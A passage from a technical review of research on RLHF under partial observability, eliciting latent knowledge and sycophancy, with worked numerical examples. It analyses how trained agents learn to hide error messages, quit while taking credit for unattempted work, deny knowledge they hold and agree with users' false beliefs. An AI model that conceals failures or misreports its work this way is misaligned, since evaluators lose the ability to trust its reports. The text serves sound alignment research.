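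Python contributes the same amount to all three options below, so we can leave it out of the sums. A quiet success is worth 5, a verbose success is worth 5 − r, a failure is worth −1, and quitting after Python is worth 0. The evaluator's trust, t, is the probability she gives to a quiet success when the log is silent, so she values a silent log at 5t. Suppose again that r is 1 and the installation succeeds half the time.

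| Option | True return | Apparent return, trust 0.9 | Apparent return, trust 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quit after Python | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install quietly | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2 | 0.5 × 4.5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.75 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.25 |
| Install verbosely | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With a trusting evaluator, the agent quits and takes credit for an installation it never attempted. With a distrustful one, it gives up 0.5 of true return to display its successes. Quiet installation is the best option, but the agent doesn't choose it at any level of trust, because quitting always leaves a silent log, while quiet installation sometimes leaves an error message.

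If p is the chance of success, quitting beats verbose installation when 5t is above p(5 − r) − (1 − p), or

t > (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5.

With these numbers, the threshold is 0.3. If the installation succeeds 90% of the time, the threshold rises to 0.7, because an agent that usually succeeds has more to gain by showing its work. If the evaluator dislikes long logs so much that r = 4, the threshold at even odds falls to zero. Quitting then scores best with any trust at all, even though she wanted a shorter log.

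### The simulations

Lang and colleagues tested these predictions in tabular environments, small enough for a program to list every state. They simulated an evaluator who chose according to the belief model, and gave the learning software her exact choice probabilities for all pairs of trajectories. The software fitted a reward to each state in the standard way, then found the best policy for that reward by value iteration, which repeatedly updates the estimated value of each state until the estimates settle.

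They ran the CUDA case with a chance of success of 0.5 and suspicion of 0.5, and with a chance of success of 0.1 and suspicion of 0.9. They ran the NumPy case at both levels of trust in the table. In each setting, all ten training runs produced the predicted policy. They then fixed the chance of success at 0.5 and varied the penalty and the evaluator's belief. The switching point matched the formula for every combination in the CUDA case and all but four in the NumPy case. In those four, the agent installed verbosely when the formula predicted that it would quit.

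The mismatches probably arise because the software assigned rewards to states, whereas the formula requires scores for whole trajectories. The agent can also try NumPy before Python, which fails with a visible error. The evaluator considers that failure 1 worse than doing nothing. After Python, she considers a failure 1 + 5t worse than quitting, because quitting leaves a silent log that she values at 5t. A single reward for the failure state can't match both differences. A compromise makes quitting look somewhat worse than she thinks it is and failure after Python somewhat better, which favours verbose installation. The CUDA case has no such conflict, because Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator is equally suspicious of silence before and after the driver installation.

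The simulations confirm the algebra and show that the predictions mostly hold under this simpler way of fitting rewards. They provide no evidence about real evaluators, because the simulated evaluator was built to follow the model.

### Cases that strain the definitions

Compared with quiet installation, the agent that quits after Python meets the definitions of both deceptive inflation and overjustification. At a trust of 0.9, the overestimation error rises from 0 to 4.5 and the apparent return from 1.75 to 4.5, which is deceptive inflation. The underestimation error falls from 0.25 to 0 and the true return from 2 to 0, which is overjustification. Lang and colleagues call the case deceptive inflation in their discussion but mark both failures in their results table. Overjustification fits only technically, as it did for the superficial cleaning robot.

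An evaluator can also overrate the best possible policy. Suppose four options are worth 10, 6, 2 and 0. The evaluator can't tell the first two apart or the last two apart. If she thinks the options within each pair are equally likely, either of the first two looks worth 8 and either of the last two looks worth 1. An attempt at the option worth 10 ends in the one worth 0 in 60% of cases, so the attempt is worth 4 on average and looks worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.8. Training correctly selects the option worth 6, which looks worth 8. The evaluator overrates it by 2, but this isn't deceptive inflation because there is no better policy to compare it with.

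Whether the evaluator overrates or underrates a policy can depend on an option the agent never takes. In the earlier example with four options, training settled on one worth 6, which the evaluator underrated at 5.5 because it couldn't distinguish that option from one worth 5. Suppose the option worth 5 were instead worth 12 and still carried a small risk of disaster. Both options would then look worth 9. Training would still choose the option worth 6 to avoid the risk, but the evaluator would overrate it by 3.

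In another case, the agent hides bad luck. Lang and colleagues describe this case abstractly, but it could work as follows. On some mornings, the agent loses an hour to a problem worth −10. It can then spend another hour on a repair worth 2 or go straight to routine work worth 0. On other mornings there is no problem, and the agent does an hour of useful work worth 2 before the routine work. The evaluator sees only how long the agent takes to reach the routine work. A two-hour delay can only mean a problem followed by a repair, so she correctly values it at −8. A one-hour delay could mean either an unrepaired problem or useful work. If she thinks these equally likely, she values it at 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 2 = −4. The agent therefore learns to skip the repair, which makes a bad morning worse (−10 instead of −8) but harder to recognise.

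If the signs are reversed, the agent instead wastes time to reveal good luck. Suppose it sometimes starts with a windfall worth 10, and spending an extra hour reduces the total by 2. Going straight to routine work is worth 10, but the evaluator may mistake the windfall for a wasted hour worth −2, and so estimates the value as 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4. Wasting the extra hour is worth 8 and the evaluator estimates it correctly, so training selects it. The agent has no wrongdoing to conceal in either version. The incentive arises because the evaluator rates the whole morning, including the part the agent didn't control.

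### What trust and suspicion predict

These cases suggest that, if the agent's options and the evaluators' values stay the same, an agent trained by trusting evaluators should learn to hide errors, while one trained by suspicious evaluators should learn to show its work even when this makes the outcome worse. To test this, researchers could tell one group of evaluators that agents often discard error messages and another that they rarely do, then train an agent on each group's choices.

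When the behaviour switches depends on the stakes. In the CUDA case with r = 1, an evaluator who is 80% suspicious of a silent log still gets hidden errors, although Filan suggested that this much suspicion would lead to over-explanation. Another of Lang and colleagues' examples, with numbers added, switches much earlier. A robot can stay where it is, which is worth 3, enter a forbidden room, which is worth −8 but looks the same to the evaluator, or walk past a camera, which is worth 2. With only 10% suspicion, the evaluator values staying put at 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−8) = 1.9, which is less than 2, so the robot walks past the camera. Emmons gave Filan a domestic version, in which a child who is supposed to be cleaning keeps carrying a broom through the living room so that his parents, who are trying to watch television, will notice.

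Suspicion produces this kind of display only if the agent can prove what it did. If the agent couldn't log CUDA errors, training would select the hidden-error installation over stopping, whatever the level of suspicion. When CUDA was worth trying, logging the errors had no downside, so suspicion led to the best policy.

The KL penalty would make the switch gradual. Suppose the base policy hides errors in half of its CUDA installations, the chance of success is 0.5 and the optimisation strength β is 1. At a suspicion of 0.5, hiding looks better by 1, so the trained agent hides errors in 73% of its installations. At a suspicion of 0.9, hiding looks worse by 0.2, but the agent still hides errors in 45%. An experiment should therefore measure the change in the rate of hiding, which would not drop to zero at the threshold.

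In both installation cases, wasteful displays of work do less harm than the concealment they replace. When CUDA is unlikely to install, the logged attempt is worth −2.5 and the hidden one −3.4. In the NumPy case, verbose installation is worth 1.5 and quitting is worth 0. The evaluator values the displayed work correctly, and she never undervalues the concealed option, because it is the worst of the possible explanations for what she sees. So if the displayed work looks better to her, it really is better. It may still be much worse than the best option, as it is in both cases.

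Experience could also keep evaluators suspicious. An evaluator who checks the silent logs of an agent trained to hide errors learns to distrust silence, as the robot's owner learned to distrust a tidy room. Further training then teaches the agent to log its errors, so it stops producing silent logs. Even when CUDA hardly ever installs and the agent should stop after installing the driver, the evaluator never sees a silent log that hides no error and might restore her trust.

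## What feedback cannot settle when the evaluator's view is known

In the installation cases, training went wrong partly because the software treated the evaluator's choices as judgements of everything that had happened. Suppose the developers correct this mistake by giving the software the log she read and a description of what she believed when she read it, and they collect as many comparisons as they like. Lang and colleagues ask how much the software could then learn about her true returns.

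### Changes that leave every choice the same

The evaluator's beliefs form a matrix, B, with one row for each observation and one column for each trajectory. The owner of the cleaning robot has this belief matrix:

| | Thorough clean, no leak | Thorough clean, leak | Superficial clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy room | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Puddle | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying B by the true returns (8, 4 and 5) gives the expected returns from before, 7 for a tidy room and 4 for a puddle. Her choices depend on the true returns only through these two numbers.

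If the first return rises by 1 and the third falls by 2, a tidy room is still worth 2/3 × 9 + 1/3 × 3 = 7, so she makes the same choices. The matrix B sends the change (1, 0, −2) to zero. The changes that B sends to zero form its kernel, ker B, which here consists of the multiples of (1, 0, −2).

Some of these changes reverse the decision. Subtracting (1, 0, −2) from the true returns gives 7, 4 and 7, which makes superficial cleaning (7) better than thorough cleaning (5.5 on average). Standard RLHF infers these same apparent returns. So even software with a perfect model of the owner's beliefs could reach the same wrong answer, because an owner who really had those values would make the same choices.

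### What the structure of rewards can add

The software may be able to rule out some of these changes if it builds returns from rewards for individual states, because trajectories often share states and so their returns can't vary independently. Lang and colleagues write Γ for the operation that adds up the rewards along a trajectory. Its image, im Γ, is the set of all return functions that can arise this way.

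For example, suppose a visitor sometimes moves the sofa after the robot has finished. The owner then sees the floor underneath, and her choices show that a thorough clean is worth 3 more than a superficial one. If moving the sofa doesn't change the reward for the floor's state, the difference is also 3 on ordinary days. A tidy room is worth 7, so a thorough clean must be worth 8 and a superficial one 5. The change (1, 0, −2) is now ruled out because it would alter her choices when she sees the floor.

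Lang and colleagues' Theorem 5.2 combines the two conditions. With unlimited comparisons and a correct model of the evaluator, a return function G̃ fits all her choices if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ is in ker B ∩ im Γ and c is a constant.

The ambiguity is the intersection ker B ∩ im Γ. As under full observation, the evaluator's choices determine the evaluator's expected returns, BG, up to a constant. If two return functions have the same BG, B sends their difference to zero, so the difference is in ker B. Both functions come from state rewards, so their difference does too, which places it in im Γ. When the evaluator sees everything, B changes nothing, so the ambiguity is zero and we recover the result of Skalse and colleagues.

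If observations are deterministic and two trajectories look the same, there are fewer observations than trajectories, so ker B contains a nonzero vector whatever the evaluator believes. Only the restriction to im Γ can then remove the ambiguity. Random noise can be less harmful. Lang and colleagues show that if observations are suitably noisy versions of the trajectories, the choices determine the returns even if the software doesn't know what the evaluator saw. This requires an evaluator who gives every trajectory a nonzero prior probability and updates by Bayes' rule.

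### Why CUDA stays ambiguous and NumPy does not

In the CUDA case, a successful installation prints the same message whether or not the agent had arranged to discard errors. Both kinds of success are worth 11. Suppose the evaluator thinks they are equally likely when she sees the message. She would make the same choices if success were worth 12 with errors discarded and 10 with errors logged, because the average would still be 11. If the installation had a 50% chance of success, discarding errors would then be worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.5 and logging them 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3, so the software would train the agent to hide errors. Lang and colleagues point out that nothing in the feedback limits the size of this imaginary bonus for hiding.

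The evaluator's choices also don't determine how she values each of the two outcomes behind a silent log. At a suspicion of 0.5, a silent log after the driver installation is worth −2, the average of 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure. The average would be the same if stopping were worth 0 and a hidden failure −4. A hidden failure would then be no worse than a logged one, which is also worth −4, so we can't even tell from her choices that she dislikes concealment.

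This second gap exists because Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator is equally suspicious of silence before and after the driver installation. Visible failures show that the driver is worth 1. If her suspicion differed between the two silent logs, then after allowing for the driver, the logs would give two different averages of the same two unknown values, and the software could solve for both. For the same reason, evaluators with different beliefs could reveal more than evaluators who all think alike, if they share the same values and their individual beliefs are known to the software.

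In the NumPy case, the evaluator can't tell a quiet success from quitting after Python, but she can tell all the other trajectories apart. Trying NumPy before Python fails visibly, and we can infer from her choices that this is 1 worse than doing nothing. A visible failure after Python must also be 1 worse than quitting, because in both comparisons a failure state replaces an idle one. We can therefore infer from her rating of that failure that quitting is worth 0 (again leaving out Python's own contribution). A silent log is worth 5t at trust t. Since all of that value comes from the possibility of a quiet success, a quiet success must be worth 5t/t = 5, as long as t is above zero.

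Standard RLHF couldn't fit both failures with a single reward, but software that knows her beliefs can.

### A proof of concept

Lang and colleagues repeated their simulations with the belief matrix built into the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces.

| Setting | Standard RLHF | With the belief matrix | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success, suspicion 0.5 | Hides errors | Hides errors | Log errors |
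| CUDA, 10% success, suspicion 0.9 | Logs errors | Stops after the driver | Stop after the driver |
| NumPy, 50% success, trust 0.9 | Quits after Python | Installs quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% success, trust 0.1 | Installs verbosely | Installs quietly | Install quietly |

Modelling the evaluator's view gave the best policy in three of the four settings. Lang and colleagues attribute the failure in the first CUDA setting to ambiguity. The second setting is also ambiguous, and they attribute the success there to luck. All ten training runs gave the same policy, so the starting values or the fitting procedure probably happened to favour a suitable return function.

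The second setting's larger margin for error also helped. In the first setting, inflating the value of hidden success by a little over 0.5 and deflating that of logged success by the same amount makes hiding look best. In the second, success is so rare that the same kind of change would have to exceed 35 before the agent preferred either installation to stopping. The gap in the silent logs is more dangerous, because undervaluing stopping by more than 3.5 would make the agent attempt the installation. The apparent returns undervalue stopping by 5.4 and still fit the feedback.

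Correcting the software leaves the evaluator's own opinion unchanged. In the second CUDA setting, the agent that stops is worth 1, but she values it at −4.4 and the agent that logs errors at −2.5. A developer who used her ratings to choose between the two finished agents would pick the worse one.

A correct model of the evaluator can also make the result worse. Lang and colleagues construct a case where some return functions fit the feedback but have optimal policies that are worse than the policy from standard RLHF. They suggest looking for methods that find safe return functions among those that fit the feedback, or that act cautiously when several fit.

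### Errors in the assumed beliefs

In practice, developers would know the belief matrix only roughly. Theorem 5.4 covers small errors, on the condition that the ambiguity is zero. Suppose the matrix that the software uses differs from the true one by at most ρ, and the software chooses the return function G̃ whose expected returns come closest to the evaluator's real ones. Then, for small enough ρ,

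‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × Q,

where the double bars measure the size of a vector. Q is a number that depends on the true belief matrix and the possible return functions. It can become very large when the matrix almost sends some possible return function to zero. The theorem also limits how much true return the resulting policy can lose.

The NumPy case shows why Q matters. If the true trust is t and the software assumes t′, it infers that a quiet success is worth 5t/t′. With a true trust of 0.9, the inferred value is at least 4.5 whatever the software assumes. This exceeds the value of a verbose success, which is 4, so the agent always correctly installs quietly. With a true trust of 0.1, any assumed trust above 0.125 makes verbose installation look better. Assuming 0.2, for example, lowers the inferred value to 2.5. An evaluator who almost never credits silence provides little information about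 what a quiet success is worth, so a small error in her assumed trust has a large effect.

More comparisons wouldn't reveal the mistake. A silent log worth 0.5 could mean a trust of 0.1 and a quiet success worth 5, or a trust of 0.2 and a quiet success worth 2.5. Lang and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Mindermann and Armstrong that software can't learn both how a person chooses and what the person values without further assumptions. Information about evaluators' beliefs therefore has to come from another source, such as asking them what they think happened.

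Lang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a serious obstacle. Beliefs differ from person to person, and even for a perfectly rational evaluator, developers would have to specify how likely she considered each possible policy before she saw anything. Since people don't really hold beliefs about whole histories, Lang and colleagues suggest modelling evaluators' expectations about the features they care about.

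### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré develop this suggestion. Each trajectory has a list of true feature strengths, and each observation has a list of the strengths the evaluator believes are present. The software has both lists but not the value she places on each feature. Their main theory also assumes that she can give each observation a numerical value, which provides more information than a comparison. An appendix covers comparisons.

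Their central result, Theorem 2.11, shows that the ambiguity disappears if the true feature list of every possible trajectory is a weighted sum of lists that the evaluator believed she was seeing. If the software starts with no information about her values, this condition is also necessary.

In one example, an evaluator rates code by whether it contains vulnerabilities or syntax errors and whether it is simple and valid. She reads four pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Because she never believes she is looking at a vulnerability, her ratings contain no information about how much she dislikes them, and a return function that rewards vulnerabilities fits her ratings perfectly.

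Adding code with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices solves the problem, even though she still misses the other one. Suppose she rates a valid piece at 2 and an otherwise identical piece with a visible vulnerability at −3. The software can infer that a vulnerability lowers her rating by 5, and subtract 5 from her rating of the piece where she missed one. So evaluators don't have to catch every mistake, as long as they sometimes recognise mistakes of the same kind. But this correction requires detecting the missed vulnerability, and if developers had a reliable way of doing that, they could tell the evaluator about it.

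Lang and Forré therefore relax the assumption that developers know the evaluator's own features. A substitute model covers hers if, whatever her values are, it can reproduce both the true returns and her ratings. If the substitute covers her model and has no ambiguity, the software can use it to infer the correct returns (Theorem 3.2). Coverage holds, for example, if a linear map translates the substitute's features into hers, both for what is true and for what she believes.

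The paper proposes looking for such features inside large pretrained models. The idea comes from work on sparse autoencoders, which map a model's internal activity linearly to features that people can interpret. The paper is theoretical, contains no experiments and presents this proposal as preliminary. The substitute for the evaluator's model would have to represent her mistakes as well as the facts. A richer set of features is more likely to cover hers, but the substitute's ambiguity is always at least as large as that of her own model, so removing it may take more varied ratings.

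### Paying for a fuller view

Developers could instead pay for some judgements based on full information and combine them with cheaper ones, as Lang and colleagues also suggest. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a budget between the two. They trained language models on questions with two possible answers. A correct label cost $1 in an invented currency, and a weak label, produced by a much smaller model, usually cost $0.10. They trained the larger model on the weak labels first and then on the correct ones.

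Buying only weak labels worked best with a small budget, a mixture of weak and correct labels with a medium one, and only correct labels with a large one. At $65, the most accurate model used only weak labels and scored 70%. At $257, the best model used 90% weak labels and scored 77%. At $1,025, the best share of weak labels fell to 30% and accuracy rose to 82%, and at $4,097, correct labels alone gave 87%. Putting two example questions with answers in the prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 percentage points at the same cost. Larger models needed fewer labels, and GPT-4o-mini needed only ten examples to reach 92% on a test of general knowledge.

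These proportions may not carry over to evaluators with a partial view. The small model made mistakes, but its labels were still informative enough to move the larger model in the right direction. In the CUDA case, no number of additional cheap comparisons would close the gaps, but a few well-chosen expensive ones would. Fully informed evaluators could compare success with errors discarded to success with errors logged, and stopping to a hidden failure, enough times to measure how often they prefer each. Developers have to know which trajectories look alike to choose these comparisons. Mallen and Belrose also note that they tested only two-way classification and that it is unclear how closely their tasks resemble work that challenges human experts.

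### Asking the model

An agent that quit after installing Python has access to the fact that it never installed NumPy, so the evaluator could ask it. A reliable answer would give her an almost full view without anyone modelling her beliefs. But getting a reliable answer is difficult, a problem Christiano, Cotra and Xu named "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) restates a distinction between two ways a model might answer. A "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. When the judge's conclusion is correct, both give the same answer, so rewarding correct answers can't separate them. When the judge is wrong, rewarding the answers the judge believes favours the simulator. As with the ambiguity in returns, two very different rules fit the same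 feedback. In 2024, Lang and colleagues described the problem as unsolved and noted that solving it also requires translating the model's concepts into human ones.

Some evidence suggests that models contain correct information that their answers leave out. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites experiments in which simple linear probes recovered correct answers from a model's internal activity even when its output was wrong. The paper's own method trains a second persona within the model to report what the first leaves out. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* instead trains a model on several levels of oversight, then asks it to respond as though to an ideal evaluator. If no evaluator in training was ideal, the result depends on how the model extrapolates.

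In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it when asked directly. Models in one family replied as if the user were female but denied knowing this. The researchers, who knew the secrets, then gave another language model various tools for guessing them. In every setting, the most effective tools supplied the opening words of the trained model's answer and let it continue, which often led it to reveal what it otherwise denied knowing.

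Cywiński and colleagues could score the guesses because they had chosen the secrets themselves. A developer who asks an agent about something missing from the log doesn't already know the answer. To find out how often the agent's reports are true, the developer would have to check some of them against the full record, which again requires seeing more than the log contains.

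## How optimisation increases agreement with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you stop exercising, and adds that they think it can. It can't, but an evaluator couldn't learn that from any log. The researchers divide the possible replies into those that agree with the false belief and those that correct it, and work out how optimising a reward changes the share that agree.

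### Reweighting the base policy

As before, the optimal policy under a KL penalty reweights the base policy, giving each answer y the weight w(y) = e^(βr(y)). Writing E for an average over the base policy's answers,

π(y) = π_base(y) × w(y) / Z, where Z = E[w].

Let g(y) be any property of an answer that we can express as a number, such as its length. The average of g under the trained policy is E[g × w] / Z, so training changes the average by

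E[g × w] / Z − E[g] = (E[g × w] − E[g] × E[w]) / Z = Cov(g, w) / Z.

The covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. It is positive if answers with a high g tend to have high weights. This is Theorem 1 in Shapira and colleagues' paper, and it applies even to properties that evaluators didn't consider. If accurate answers tend to be longer, training for accuracy makes answers longer even if nobody prefers longer answers.

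### Agreeing and correcting answers

For sycophancy on a single prompt, g is 1 if the answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Let p be the base policy's rate of agreement, m1 the average weight of its agreeing answers and m0 the average weight of its correcting answers. Then Z = p × m1 + (1 − p) × m0, and the theorem becomes

change in agreement = p × (1 − p) × (m1 − m0) / Z.

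Training multiplies the odds of agreement, p / (1 − p), by m1/m0, so agreement rises exactly when m1 is greater than m0.

In the simplest case, all agreeing answers have one reward and all correcting answers have another. The difference between these rewards is the reward tilt, Δ, and m1/m0 = e^(βΔ). The same formula holds if rewards vary within each group, as long as the two distributions differ only by a shift of Δ. If βΔ = 0.8, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 2.23.

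| Agreement before | Odds before | Odds after | Agreement after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.022 | 2.2% | +1.2 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.56 | 36% | +16 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.23 | 69% | +19 |
| 99% | 99 | 220 | 99.5% | +0.5 |

When optimisation is weak, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr. The weights then depend on the rewards almost in a straight line, and the change in agreement is approximately

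β × Cov(g, r) = β × p × (1 − p) × Δ,

where Δ is now the difference between the two groups' mean rewards, whatever the shape of the distributions. For small enough β, the sign of the tilt therefore decides whether agreement rises or falls, which is Theorem 2 applied to one prompt. With p at 20% and βΔ at 0.1, the approximation gives a rise of 1.6 points and the exact formula 1.65. At 0.8 they give 12.8 and 15.7.

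The average change in agreement across prompts depends on the base rates as well as the tilts. Suppose βΔ is +0.8 on a third of the prompts, where the base policy agrees half the time, and −0.8 on the rest, where it agrees 2% of the time. Agreement rises by 19 points on the first group and falls by 1.1 on the second, so the average rises by 5.6 points even though the reward favours correction on most prompts. Shapira and colleagues found a positive tilt on roughly 30–40% of prompts, but we can't tell from that share alone whether the overall rate will rise or fall.

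### A confident base policy barely moves

The factor p × (1 − p) is 0.25 when the base policy agrees half the time, but only about 0.01 when it agrees 1% of the time. At 1%, training has few agreeing answers to promote. Shapira and colleagues conclude that training barely amplifies agreement when the base policy gives the correct answer a high probability, whatever the user believes.

This protection has a limit, since the odds still more than double in the table's first row. Raising agreement from 1% to 50% would take a βΔ of 4.6, nearly six times the value used there, and a strongly optimised policy could reach it. The protection also depends on the model staying confident after the user states the false belief, because the formula uses the rate of agreement at that point. A model may say that muscle can't turn into fat 99 times out of 100 when asked neutrally, yet agree with 30 out of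 100 users who say they think it can.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that studies that count how often a model changes its answer can confuse how far a user's claim moves the model with how firmly the model held its answer beforehand. Suppose a claim multiplies the odds of a false answer by 7.4 in two models. If the first model gave that answer 5% of the time without the claim, it now gives it 28% of the time, while a second model that started at 1% reaches only 7%. The claim changed the odds by the same factor in both, but the second model looks much less sycophantic. According to the paper, post-training changes how firmly a model holds its answers far more than it changes the effect of the claim.

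A model that already agrees with nearly everyone has little room to become more sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests of sycophancy, two of them with broader definitions, to measure three open models after each stage of training. After instruction tuning but before preference training, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The test closest to the narrow definition counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. On that test, the rate rose for one model (from 60.5% to 63.8%) and fell for the other two (from 53.4% to 48.0% and from 50.9% to 45.1%).

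The theorem is compatible with a fall in agreement, because a negative tilt would produce one. It takes the base policy as given, so it explains how preference training changes the rate of agreement but not how instruction tuning brought that rate to 50% or 60%.

### Choosing the best of N answers

Developers can also apply a reward model without further training, by drawing N answers from the base policy and keeping the one with the highest reward. To describe this exactly, let U(y) be the share of the base policy's answers whose reward is no higher than that of y. If there are no ties, a given draw beats the other N − 1 with probability U(y)^(N−1). Any of the N draws may be the winner, so the selected answer is y with probability

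π_N(y) = N × π_base(y) × U(y)^(N−1).

This is another reweighting of the base policy, with weight U^(N−1), which averages 1/N. The proof of the covariance theorem therefore also applies here, and the change in any property g is N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

Best-of-N can return an agreeing answer only if at least one of the N draws agrees. If each draw agrees with probability p, the rate of agreement can't exceed 1 − (1 − p)^N. It reaches this bound if agreeing answers always score higher than correcting ones, in which case a base rate of 20% rises to 36% at N = 2 and 83% at N = 8. With a base rate of 1%, the rate at N = 8 is at most 7.7%.

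Best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards, so a tiny tilt can have as much effect as a large one. If every agreeing answer scored just 0.01 higher than every correcting one, eight draws would still raise agreement from 20% to 83%. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the same tilt would raise it to only 20.2%. In practice, the rewards for agreeing and correcting answers overlap, which weakens the effect of best-of-N. If both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the agreeing mean is 0.8 higher, an agreeing answer beats a correcting one 71% of the time, and best-of-2 raises agreement from 20% to 27%, compared with 36% if the rewards didn't overlap.

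### Where the tilt comes from

Optimisation amplifies a bias already in the reward. If a program checks the answers, a bias towards agreeing with false beliefs is the result of a badly written checker. In RLHF, the reward comes from evaluators' choices, so Shapira and colleagues look for the bias in those choices.

On a given prompt, a comparison between two agreeing answers shows which of them evaluators prefer, but not whether they prefer agreement to correction. That information comes from mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees and the other corrects. If P is the probability that evaluators choose the agreeing answer, the mixed-pair bias is

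B = average of log(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs.

Suppose the evaluators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the developers have unlimited comparisons. The fitted rewards then reproduce every choice probability, so for each mixed pair

r(agreeing) − r(correcting) = log(P / (1 − P)).

Averaging both sides over all mixed pairs gives Δ = B. Shapira and colleagues state in Theorem 4 only that Δ and B have the same sign, but their proof shows that the two are equal.

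If evaluators choose the agreeing answer in 69% of mixed comparisons, whichever two answers they see, the tilt is log(0.69/0.31) = 0.8. If the base policy agrees half the time, training with β = 1 produces a model that agrees 69% of the time, the same rate as the evaluators. With β = 3, the model agrees 92% of the time. Even if evaluators choose agreement in only 55% of comparisons, a tilt of 0.2, training with β = 10 raises agreement from 50% to 88%.

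The bias favours whatever the user believes, so it can be positive whether a prompt comes from someone who overestimates a risk or someone who underestimates it. Collecting prompts from both sides of a dispute therefore doesn't remove the bias.

Mixed pairs may also be scarce. If developers draw both answers from a base policy that agrees 20% of the time, 32% of the pairs are mixed, but the share falls to about 2% if the policy agrees 1% of the time. Prompts with few mixed pairs provide little direct evidence for training the reward model, so its tilt on them depends largely on how it generalises from other prompts. The theory doesn't describe this generalisation, because it treats each prompt separately and allows the reward model to take any form.

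### When choices don't fit the formula

Real choices may not follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and the fitted rewards then reproduce them only approximately. Theorem 5 limits how much this can matter. Let ε be the average error in the fitted probabilities for mixed pairs, and suppose that all the true and fitted probabilities for these pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ. The slope of the log-odds at probability P is 1 / (P(1 − P)), which within this range is at most 1 / (δ(1 − δ)). An average error of ε in the probabilities can therefore change the average log-odds by no more than ε / (δ(1 − δ)), so

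Δ ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 3 percentage points, the last term is 0.33. A mixed-pair bias of 0.8 then guarantees a tilt of at least 0.47. The guarantee disappears if the average error exceeds 7.2 points. If some probabilities are as extreme as 1% or 99%, an average error of only 0.8 points removes the guarantee, so the theorem helps little when evaluators are nearly unanimous about some pairs.

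Shapira and colleagues construct a case where the sign reverses. Answers a and b agree with the user, while c and d correct the user. Evaluators choose b over d 98% of the time, d over c 94% of the time and c over b 64% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, so no set of scores can reproduce them. Pooled choices can form a cycle even if each evaluator is consistent. Under the base policy's weights for the four answers, the mixed-pair bias is +0.32, but the best-fitting rewards have a tilt of −0.07.

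The near-unanimous choice of b over d causes most of the discrepancy. Its log-odds of 3.9 dominate the average, although evaluators choose the agreeing answer in only 48% of all mixed comparisons. The fitted rewards can't match such a large value because they also have to fit the other comparisons in the circle.

### Winning most comparisons with a lower average

Even if the Bradley-Terry formula holds exactly, agreement can win most comparisons and still have a negative tilt. Suppose that 80% of the agreeing answers each beat any correcting answer 70% of the time. The other 20% endorse the mistake in an alarming way, perhaps with dangerous advice, and win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 56% of mixed comparisons, but the tilt is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × (−4.6) = −0.24. The tilt is negative because it averages log-odds, and a 1% win rate is much further from zero in log-odds (−4.6) than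 a 70% win rate is (0.85).

Weak optimisation therefore lowers agreement slightly, but once β exceeds about 0.12, training raises it. At β = 1, training raises a 50% base rate to 65%. The alarming answers lower the average reward of the agreeing group, but strong optimisation almost eliminates them, leaving the agreeing answers that evaluators liked. In this case, the share of comparisons in which evaluators prefer the agreeing answer predicts the effect of training better than the tilt does, except when optimisation is very weak.

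The direction can also change because of rare high rewards. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while nine correcting answers in ten have a reward of 0 and the tenth, a particularly clear and tactful correction, has a reward of 5. Correcting answers average 0.5, so the tilt is +0.5. The average weights are

m1 = e^β and m0 = 0.9 + 0.1 × e^(5β).

At β = 0.2, m1 is 1.22 and m0 is 1.17, so training raises agreement from 50% to 51%. Above a β of about 0.3, the excellent corrections make m0 larger than m1, and training lowers agreement. At β = 1, m0 is 15.7 and m1 is 2.7, so agreement falls to 15%.

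If the labels are swapped, so that one agreeing answer in ten is exceptionally charming, a short test with weak optimisation would show agreement falling from 50% to 49%, but training at β = 1 would raise it to 85%. To predict the effect of strong optimisation, developers need to look at the highest rewards in each group as well as the averages.

### The smallest correction

If the evaluators' bias is too hard to remove, developers can change the reward instead. Shapira and colleagues look for the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary trained policy, among those that agree with the false belief no more often than the base policy does.

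We can find this policy by splitting the divergence into two parts. One measures the change in the overall rate of agreement, and the other measures changes in the relative probabilities of answers within the agreeing and correcting groups. The condition restricts only the overall rate, so the closest policy keeps the relative probabilities within each group unchanged and lowers the rate of agreement just enough to reach the base rate, p.

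Subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer does exactly this. It multiplies all their weights by e^(−βλ), so their relative probabilities stay the same. Agreement returns to p when e^(−βλ) × m1 = m0, which gives

λ = (1/β) × log(m1/m0).

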